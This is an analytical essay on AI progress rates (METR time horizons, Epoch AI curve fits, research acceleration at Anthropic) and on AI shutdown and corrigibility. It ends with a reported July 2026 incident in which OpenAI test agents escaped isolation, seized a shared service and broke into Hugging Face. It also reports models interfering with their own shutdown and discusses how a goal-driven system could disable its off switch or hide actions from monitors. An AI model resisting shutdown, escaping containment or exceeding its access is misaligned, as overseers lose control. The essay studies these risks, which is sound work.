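Growth can also be accelerating when it looks nearly straight on a logarithmic chart. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd plots the combined revenue of leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini. The line looks straight, but revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Todd attributes this to Anthropic's rising share of the total, as Anthropic had been growing 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to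 4-fold.

Suppose one company earns $100 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $10 million and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. An average over many AI skills could accelerate in the same way, as the fastest-growing skills come to dominate it.

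### No scale of capability has equal units

To say that AI capability is growing exponentially, we would need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists. A small step in a benchmark score could be a large improvement in capability, or the reverse. If a model that never made scientific breakthroughs started making them in 1% of its attempts, that could change the world, while going from 50% to 51% would hardly matter. Hours are equal units of time, but nobody knows whether going from a 1-hour horizon to a 2-hour one is as big an improvement as going from 10 hours to 20, or from 10 to 11.

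We can still make some claims about progress despite this objection. Lewis accepts that a higher score usually indicates a better model, so we can rank models. We can say how fast a particular measure is rising, if we name the measure and don't treat it as capability itself. We can also say when a model first did something, such as break a cipher.

Evidence of a sudden change of pace is also fairly robust to the choice of scale. Suppose an index rises by 1 point a month until it reaches 100, and then by 2 points a month. If every value is squared, the new index rises by about 200 points a month just before the change and about 400 just after it. The pace still doubles at the same moment, because squaring stretches the scale about equally just before and just after the change. Rescaling can remove a gradual speed-up, however. For example, taking logarithms turns 1, 2, 4, 8 into a straight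 line.

In real data, though, a break can show up on one measure and not on another, so a single measure can make the picture look clearer than it is. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose experiments, compared with human experts. It found a break in the trend when it compared the computing needed to reach the same score, and after that break the AI systems' advantage doubled every 1.7 to 5 months. When it compared performance instead, it found no significant break (p = 0.12) and a single trend that doubled about every 13.5 months.

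### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure AI progress in units that people understand. METR hires skilled professionals, gives them the same instructions the AI agents will get, and times them on each task. About four people typically attempt each one. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people took 1 hour and 4 hours, the result is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.

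METR then runs each AI agent six times on every task. A program scores the results, and reviewers check any runs in which the agent may have exploited a loophole. Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person t minutes. The number α is higher for more capable agents, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which both sides equal zero, so it is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, or just over two hours. The same agent would have an 80% chance of success at tasks of only about 26 minutes.

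A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one problem each. METR wants long tasks that are harder to split up, such as fixing a complicated program in which each repair reveals a new fault.

### From seven months to 3.6

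In March 2025, METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a faster-than-exponential curve. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced some of the tasks, added more long ones and re-estimated the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
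|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time is shorter for later starting dates, which suggests that progress has accelerated. But changing the tasks also made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. The choice of tasks could make little difference to the top row, because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

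In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that AI models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. With a doubling time of d months, a 27-hour horizon grows to 27 × 2^(12/d) hours in a year.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon after one year | 89 hours | 272 hours |
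| Time until the horizon is 167 hours, a working month | 18 months | 9.5 months |

These projections assume that the chosen rate continues, and that rate is uncertain. On METR's earlier tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Going from there to 27 hours in a year would mean a doubling time of about five months, not 3.6. METR's estimate is more reliable than this rough comparison, which mixes two sets of tasks, but the difference illustrates how much the estimated rate can depend on the tasks used.

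Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are a useful check. She predicted that METR's figure would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40. The older trend alone implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she allowed for some acceleration. In March she predicted 100 hours or more. With a few weeks of the year left, the figure is 27 hours, which is much closer to the 24-hour forecast, although METR has since changed its tasks and the figure covers only public models.

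The evidence is thinner outside software. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Naam found much slower growth on tasks that OpenAI's staff delegate. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check.

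### Two re-analyses of METR's data

In METR's formula, each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data, and their version predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's. Difficulty rose fairly evenly with each doubling, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

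The flat stretch may have exaggerated progress for a while. METR's estimates rise from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out less than a year later, and much of that increase was over the easy part of the scale. But the flat stretch can't explain the increase from one hour to 27 hours. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate a model's horizon, so the trend isn't built into the method.

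The other re-analysis, by ErnestScribbler in November, examined the human times. Errors in these can shift the horizons a lot, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if METR's contractors take twice as long as they should on every task, measured horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours should be half an hour, 1 hour and 2 hours, which double at the same rate.

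An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look too short relative to the easy ones, and METR would underestimate how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR. Few people have attempted the longest tasks. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

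### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

METR's early finding that growth was exponential used models released before April 2025. A year later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. A straight line in the logarithm of the time horizon would mean a constant doubling time, and acceleration would mean a shrinking one.

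Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date, as in the intelligence explosion example. A flexible curve can nearly always be made to fit past results, so Epoch AI tested how well each curve predicted results that hadn't been used to fit it. It fitted the curves to the early models' results, checked their predictions for the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process.

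On three of the four measures, curves that allowed for acceleration predicted better than a single straight line. The best fit overall used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

Two straight lines describe a single change of pace, after which progress is steady again. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well, so the study doesn't show whether the acceleration is over. It also can't separate the effect of reasoning from other changes at about the same time, such as heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer.

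WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. The lack of acceleration would therefore fit the view that reinforcement learning sped up progress mainly on the kinds of task it was used for. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

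The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The evidence for acceleration is therefore strong for checkable tasks but weak for other tasks.

### Rising tides and crashing waves

Even if average performance improves smoothly, a particular skill can appear suddenly. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, for example, each month's newest model might always succeed at one more task that all earlier models always failed. The average score would rise by a steady one percentage point a month, but someone who cares about a single task could see no progress for years and then complete success.

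MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes a study that compares two patterns of AI progress. In a "crashing wave", AI goes quickly from almost never succeeding at a set of tasks to almost always succeeding. In a "rising tide", it improves gradually at many tasks at once. METR's work had suggested crashing waves, with the change taking just a few years, but the MIT researchers' results favoured a rising tide.

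The difference is due to β in METR's formula, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, the horizon has to double about 7.3 times for the chance of success at a given task to rise from 10% to 90%. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes just over two years. If β is only 0.2, it takes 22 doublings, or more than six and a half years. Both findings could be right if length affects success much more on METR's software tasks than on other work.

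A rising tide of gradual improvement would give most workers time to see AI getting better at their jobs. It is less reassuring about dangerous skills, because someone looking for a flaw in a bank's software may need only one success in hundreds of attempts. The important change for that person is a rise in the success rate from 0% to 1%, which barely affects an average. Scores on individual tests can also rise very fast. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from below 1% to almost 100% in about six months.

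### Is AI speeding up AI research?

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on AI making AI research faster. The most detailed evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

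METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

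When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress and so overstated its recent acceleration. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. In July, Rob Wiblin could still describe Claude Mythos Preview as a one-off jump, after which Anthropic's index had returned to its earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that the public models alone could support that description, but argues that it fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The difference matters because a one-off jump brings all later milestones closer by the same amount, while a steeper slope also shortens the time between them.

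METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause, but thinks other things probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that 80% is too high because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45. L is research labour, whether human or AI, and C is the computing power available for research. If AI doubles L while C stays the same, progress speeds up by only 46% (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46). If the company doubles both, progress doubles. When researchers become more productive,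 a company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Once Tadepalli allows for this, his estimate of AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

His argument is based on what Anthropic had an incentive to do. The company's own figures for research computing would be direct evidence. But even if he is right, AI caused some of that spending, since the extra computing power would have been less useful without AI researchers.

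The same formula shows how a shortage of chips could limit an intelligence explosion. With C fixed, ten times as much research labour would make progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it about 13 times as fast. Both increases are still enormous, so a shortage of chips might slow an explosion without preventing one. The formula may overestimate the speedup at the extremes, though, because researchers with a hundred times as many ideas and no more computing power would have to leave most of them untested.

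METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's pilot doesn't change this, because the task was fixed and nobody had to decide what was worth trying.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR reported no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but readers can't see the analysis behind that conclusion. Even with full access, METR found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

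METR's judgment is still worth taking seriously. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work, and openly criticised the redactions. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. A factor of about two is therefore a reasonable best guess for how much Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up. It is much less clear whether AI will keep pushing that factor up, as Good's argument requires, because one year of data isn't enough to distinguish a single change of pace from the start of an intelligence explosion.

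### How pace changes warning time

A company or government that wants a warning has to choose a threshold, notice when a model crosses it and respond before a more dangerous model arrives, and faster progress makes each of these steps harder.

Measurements are often too imprecise to show when a model crosses a threshold. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The top of that range is 4.3 times the bottom, a gap equal to about seven and a half months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. Anthropic's estimates had a similar problem. In a public document in August, it said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's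 leading indicators. Based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Cotra thought by November that the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Tests can also become too easy. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based that partly on other evidence, including information from Anthropic. Harder tests take a lot of human work. Timing two people on each of 50 month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of one person's working time.

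Suppose the danger begins at a time horizon four times as long as the one that triggers the warning, so the horizon has to double twice in between. Suppose also that agreeing on a response and carrying it out takes six months.

| Pace of progress | Time from warning to danger | Time left after the response |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 1.2 months |
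| First doubling takes 3.6 months, the second 24% less | 6.3 months | About 10 days |

Going from the first pace to the second roughly halves the time between the warning and the danger but cuts the spare time by 85%, because people still take just as long to respond. An investigation as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would use up all the spare time in the second and third cases. Steady exponential growth can therefore leave too little time to respond, even if progress never accelerates again. The most practical remedy is to agree on the response before the warning comes, which could save much of the six months.

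## Would a capable system let itself be switched off?

The simplest response people could agree on in advance is to turn the dangerous system off. Alan Turing mentioned the idea in *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a BBC radio lecture that mainly defended comparing computers with brains. He said that even if we could keep thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled as a species. Whether we could turn a machine off depends partly on whether it would try to stop us.

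### Why almost any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro told an AI conference that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown unless its designers were very careful. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the published transcript, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so if chess is its only goal, it will give a very low rating to any action that lets someone turn it off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding the argument, but that very smart people kept disputing it.

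Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, its chance of success is at most 99% unless it disables the switch. Suppose it can do so without hindering its task. Since nothing else counts towards its goal, disabling the switch is then the best plan however small the risk is, even if nobody gave the robot a fear of death.

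This reasoning applies only to a system that plans ahead, chooses actions for their results, and can affect the switch or the people who control it. Stockfish looks ahead, but it searches only sequences of legal chess moves and evaluates only positions on the board, so it cannot represent the computer being off or choose a move that affects the power supply. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project, makes this objection to Omohundro. With more computing power, a chess program would search more chess positions, but it would not start looking for ways to protect itself.

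Omohundro was instead describing a machine that could act in the world and change its own software. Even according to the blog post, a system with options outside the game could find the tactics he describes. An agent with a command line has such options, since some commands affect the computer it runs on. So a chess engine can become much better at chess without becoming harder to switch off, but we can't assume the same of a general agent that becomes better at planning.

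### Does self-preservation have to be built in?

In 2019 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that the worry confused machines with animals. Animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, they wrote, whereas AI systems have none unless somebody builds one in. They argued that AI systems can therefore be intelligent and still serve whatever goals we choose.

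*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public online discussion in which Russell answered by pointing out that the coffee robot has no instincts and avoids shutdown only so that it can fetch coffee. Researchers call this instrumental convergence because systems with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

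Russell is right that a system doesn't need an instinct for self-preservation to resist being switched off. LeCun replied that he understood this, but that the problem would arise only if people who could build a superintelligent machine were foolish enough to give it a goal without safeguards. He compared this to building a car without brakes. He argued that designers could include safeguards in the objective and add more when they saw unexpected behaviour, and that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have no reason to avoid shutdown once it had delivered it.

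Zador added that attacking people would be risky for a robot, because they would retaliate. If tampering with the switch carried a 5% chance that people would notice and stop the coffee robot, the robot would do better to accept the 1% risk of shutdown. But this deterrent weakens as a system gets better at avoiding detection.

They also disagreed about what to learn from Facebook, which had once chosen what to show people by maximising clicks. LeCun cited the company's later change of objective as an example of people correcting a mistake. Russell took the episode as proof that competent people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. Both points are fair, but Facebook's mistake was easy to correct, because software that ranks posts does nothing to stop anyone from changing it.

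LeCun has kept his view. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects future systems to have built-in guardrails that make them "safe by construction". In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he predicts that people will still be the boss of AI research assistants that solve individual problems better than people do.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection. He accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that a system will therefore seek it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, if a robot's goals gave 10 points for fetching coffee and 50 for obeying a request to stop, it would stop when asked.

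This is a gap in the argument, though it leaves open whether developers can reliably give systems the right mixture of goals. Thorstad thinks language models give some grounds for optimism. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. But the Claude models that broke into real systems during tests have shown that a good answer to a question is weak evidence of what an agent will do in the middle of a task. In experiments, some leading models have interfered with their own shutdown, although clearer instructions usually made this much less frequent.

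### The off-switch game

Russell's solution is to make a system uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, models a robot that aims to do whatever is most valuable to a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act without giving the person a chance to stop it. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

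Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance that its action is worth +10 to the person and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. Suppose also that the person always judges correctly.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |

Letting the person decide is worth 2 points more than acting, because it avoids a 10% chance of losing 20. The robot doesn't need a separate rule about obeying people, because it aims to avoid harming the person, and being switched off is evidence that its action would have been harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person judges perfectly, deferring is never worse than the other two options, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

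Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10(1 − ε) − 0.1 × 20ε = 9 − 11ε

This is more than 7 only if ε is below 2/11, or about 18%. If the person is wrong 30% of the time, deferring is worth 5.7, so the robot does better to act without asking. Sometimes we would want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

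A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by deferring. If it is sure the action is worth +10, acting gives 10 and deferring gives 10(1 − ε), which is less than 10 unless the judge is perfect. If it is sure the action is worth −20, it can switch itself off and get 0, while deferring risks the judge allowing the action by mistake. The coffee robot is in this position because its designers gave it a fixed goal and no reason to doubt that goal.

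The same arithmetic suggests that deference could weaken as systems improve. Suppose a more capable robot can rule out most bad actions in advance, so that the chance of a −20 outcome falls from 10% to 1%. Acting is now worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε, so the robot should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 2% of the time. This rule is fine if the robot's estimate is right, but an overconfident robot will ignore people when they need to stop it.

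Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and more so when it has more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes the robot can learn about the action's value only from the person's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable its switch, find out whether the action is good and then decide for itself. In the example, this could give it the full 9 points with no risk from the person's mistakes.

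*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, since the simple patterns in the original paper are usually unrealistic. The robot's choice still depends on only five statistics.

### Corrigibility

The robot in the off-switch game accepts shutdown only when it expects the person's judgment to be good enough. Many researchers want a system that accepts shutdown regardless. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigibility" for this in a 2015 paper. A corrigible system tolerates or assists people's attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, and it preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds that any systems a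 corrigible system builds must also obey shutdown commands.

Soares and colleagues tried to achieve part of this by making a system indifferent to its shutdown button. The system would pursue its normal goal until somebody pressed the button, and then try to shut down. Suppose it expects 10 points if nobody presses the button and 4 points if somebody does. It then has a reason to prevent the press. If the designers add 6 points to every outcome in which somebody presses the button, the system expects 10 points either way and no longer has that reason. If they add only 5, it still has a reason to prevent the press, and if they add 7, it has a reason to get somebody to press the button.

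Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, doubt that developers could train a system to have such a precise balance. Even a perfect balance would not make the system fully corrigible, because an indifferent system has no reason to repair a broken shutdown button.

### Thornley's theorem and the missing preference

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley worked on the narrower problem of designing a system that shuts down when somebody presses the button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains his first theorem. The system can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Thornley assumes that the system has consistent preferences, plans by predicting its own later choices, and cares about tampering with the button only for its consequences.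 Under these assumptions, the system will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an online essay, explains why it is difficult to design a capable system that neither resists nor seeks shutdown. Suppose a trading system could earn £100, earn £200 or shut down. We want it to put effort into earning £200 rather than £100, but none into causing or preventing a shutdown. A system that gives every outcome a single score cannot behave this way, because shutdown would have to score the same as both £100 and £200, yet £200 has to score more than £100. The system must instead have no preference between shutdown and either sum, without treating them as equally good.

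Such a gap in its preferences may not last. The system could cause a shutdown in some situations where it would have earned £100, and prevent one equally often where it would earn £200. The overall chance of shutdown would stay the same and the system would earn more when it runs, but people would no longer control when it stops.

Thornley proposes training systems to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. He would then train them never to accept worse results at any given length in order to change the chance of shutdown. Resisting shutdown takes time and computing power that the system could have used to do better at its task however long it ran, so under this rule it would always prefer not to resist. In the comments on the essay, Thornley argues that the swapping strategy can't undo this, because it can fill gaps between preferences but not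 reverse existing ones.

Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game, without favouring longer games over shorter ones. Thorstad objects that this neutrality could make a system much less useful. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin before a scheduled shutdown, or postpone the shutdown and collect 100. An ordinary agent postpones it and gets 100 coins. An agent that is neutral about length chooses each option half the time, so it averages 50.5 coins and still interferes with its shutdown in half of cases.

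Thorstad also doubts that the theorem shows how a system would respond to a request. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up, but drops them when told to. In Thornley's set-up, nobody has asked the system to stop. A request would give the system evidence that continuing could be disastrous, as in the off-switch game, and a system that values people's wishes would have a reason not to ignore it. Thorstad concludes that a catastrophe would require a system that badly misunderstood what people want or hardly cared about it, and that Thornley has not shown that developers are likely to build one. Thorstad has not shown that they won't, so the disagreement depends on how well training works.

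Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to answer that question in 2023 with a theorem about situations that a system never met in training. They assumed that every goal that fits the training is equally likely. If the system gives enough weight to the future, then for each goal that favours shutting down in the new situation, there is an equally likely goal favouring each state the system can keep returning to. With nine such states, the system would choose to shut down at most about one time in ten.

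Thorstad rejects the assumption. Most people have never found an unattended albino snake, but they would not steal one, because what they have learned about theft applies there too. Language models also apply much of what they learn to new cases, though not perfectly. The breadth that makes a general system more powerful could therefore also help it recognise that an unfamiliar shutdown request deserves the same response as a familiar one.

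### Giving a system the goal of shutting down

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose making shutdown a system's only final goal. To get useful work out of it, people would put up obstacles to shutdown and remove them in exchange for completed tasks. For example, developers who worry about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe whose codes only a skilled hacker could break. The system would have to earn access by working unless it learned to break the codes, in which case it would shut itself down and thereby alert the developers that it had acquired a dangerous skill.

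Another advantage of the goal is that once a system has shut down, it can't do anything more to make sure it succeeded. A system told to make a thousand paperclips, by contrast, might keep using up resources to make sure it had made enough.

Soares and colleagues had already objected that such a system would manipulate people into turning it off, for instance by behaving so badly that they had no choice. Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers could make bad behaviour a slow route to shutdown by first cutting the system's computing power until it can do almost nothing. Developers could also learn from each failure and try again. This is reassuring if the system misbehaves by producing disturbing pictures, but much less so if its first attempt to get shut down is a credible threat to do serious damage.

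In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) develops the idea as a backup for other safety methods. The system's primary goal is to shut down quickly and without side effects, and its secondary goal is to be helpful. It runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments), with the outer one as strong as possible and the inner one deliberately weak. Any ability approaching a dangerous level should let the system out of the inner sandbox, where it can reach a shutdown button just outside. If developers worry about unrestricted internet access, for example, they could set up a public website that shuts the system down as soon as it visits.

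Conitzer gives four conditions that must hold for this to guarantee safety. Every dangerous ability must have a weaker version that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system with the weaker version before they build one with the dangerous version, which becomes harder if abilities improve in large jumps. The system must then press the button immediately, and people must stop building stronger systems once it has pressed the button.

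Conitzer acknowledges that these assumptions are strong. The last may be the least realistic, since a company whose product keeps shutting itself down will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. People might also come to depend on a system that worked well for years before it found a way to shut itself down.

### Rules that require models to accept shutdown

Developers can also write rules that require their models to accept shutdown. In 2025 Microsoft announced a team to build superintelligence that would be subordinate and controllable, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. In September 2026 the company published a draft code of conduct that requires its models to accept shutdown. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above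 capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task it can't complete within the rules.

This ranking is the kind of safeguard LeCun had in mind. A coffee robot that followed it would have no reason to disable its switch, because stopping on request would rank above making coffee. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to guide development with a revised version from 2027. The company will then have to test whether its models follow the ranking in situations unlike those in their training, including when somebody tells an agent to stop just before it finishes a long task.

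## Could people switch off a widely used system in time?

Even a model that complies with every shutdown request keeps running until somebody makes one. To stop a dangerous system in time, people have to notice the problem, decide to act, find every running copy, stop them all and then manage without the service. A kill switch, meaning a technical or legal arrangement for stopping an AI system in an emergency, helps mainly with stopping the copies.

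The difficulty of each step depends on who runs the system and who relies on it.

| Step | Easier if | Harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | One company runs the model and monitors what it does | Users run their own copies, or the system hides its actions |
| Decide to act | One person has the authority and a clear rule | Several operators have to agree, or stopping is expensive |
| Find every copy | The developer controls all the servers | Anyone can download the model |
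| Stop them | Operators can cut the power, network or passwords | Copies run abroad or on private machines |
| Manage without it | A tested replacement is ready | A hospital or power grid has no other way to do the work |

If a shutdown requires five independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Improving one step to 99% raises that chance only to 65%.

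In practice, the steps in switching off a system affect one another. People are less likely to stop a service they depend on if they have no replacement for it. If they notice a problem late, the system has had more time to spread. A system that can hide its actions from a monitor may also be able to hide extra copies of itself.

When failures tend to happen together, the overall success rate is higher than 59%, but that higher rate can be misleading. Suppose nine incidents in ten are easy, with a 99% chance of success at each step, and the tenth is hard, with a 9% chance at each step. Each step still succeeds 90% of the time on average, and the whole shutdown succeeds 86% of the time. But it almost never succeeds in the hard incidents, which are probably the most dangerous. A good record with ordinary incidents is therefore weak evidence that people could stop a system that was trying to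 evade them.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence so far on how people notice a problem and decide what to do about it, because Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from the internet. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

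| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board and noticed forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a shared service failed, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. The company took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
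| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face and began containing it |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise, flagged the attack within days, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, removed the intruders and rebuilt the affected machines without knowing who was behind the attack. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days after the disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

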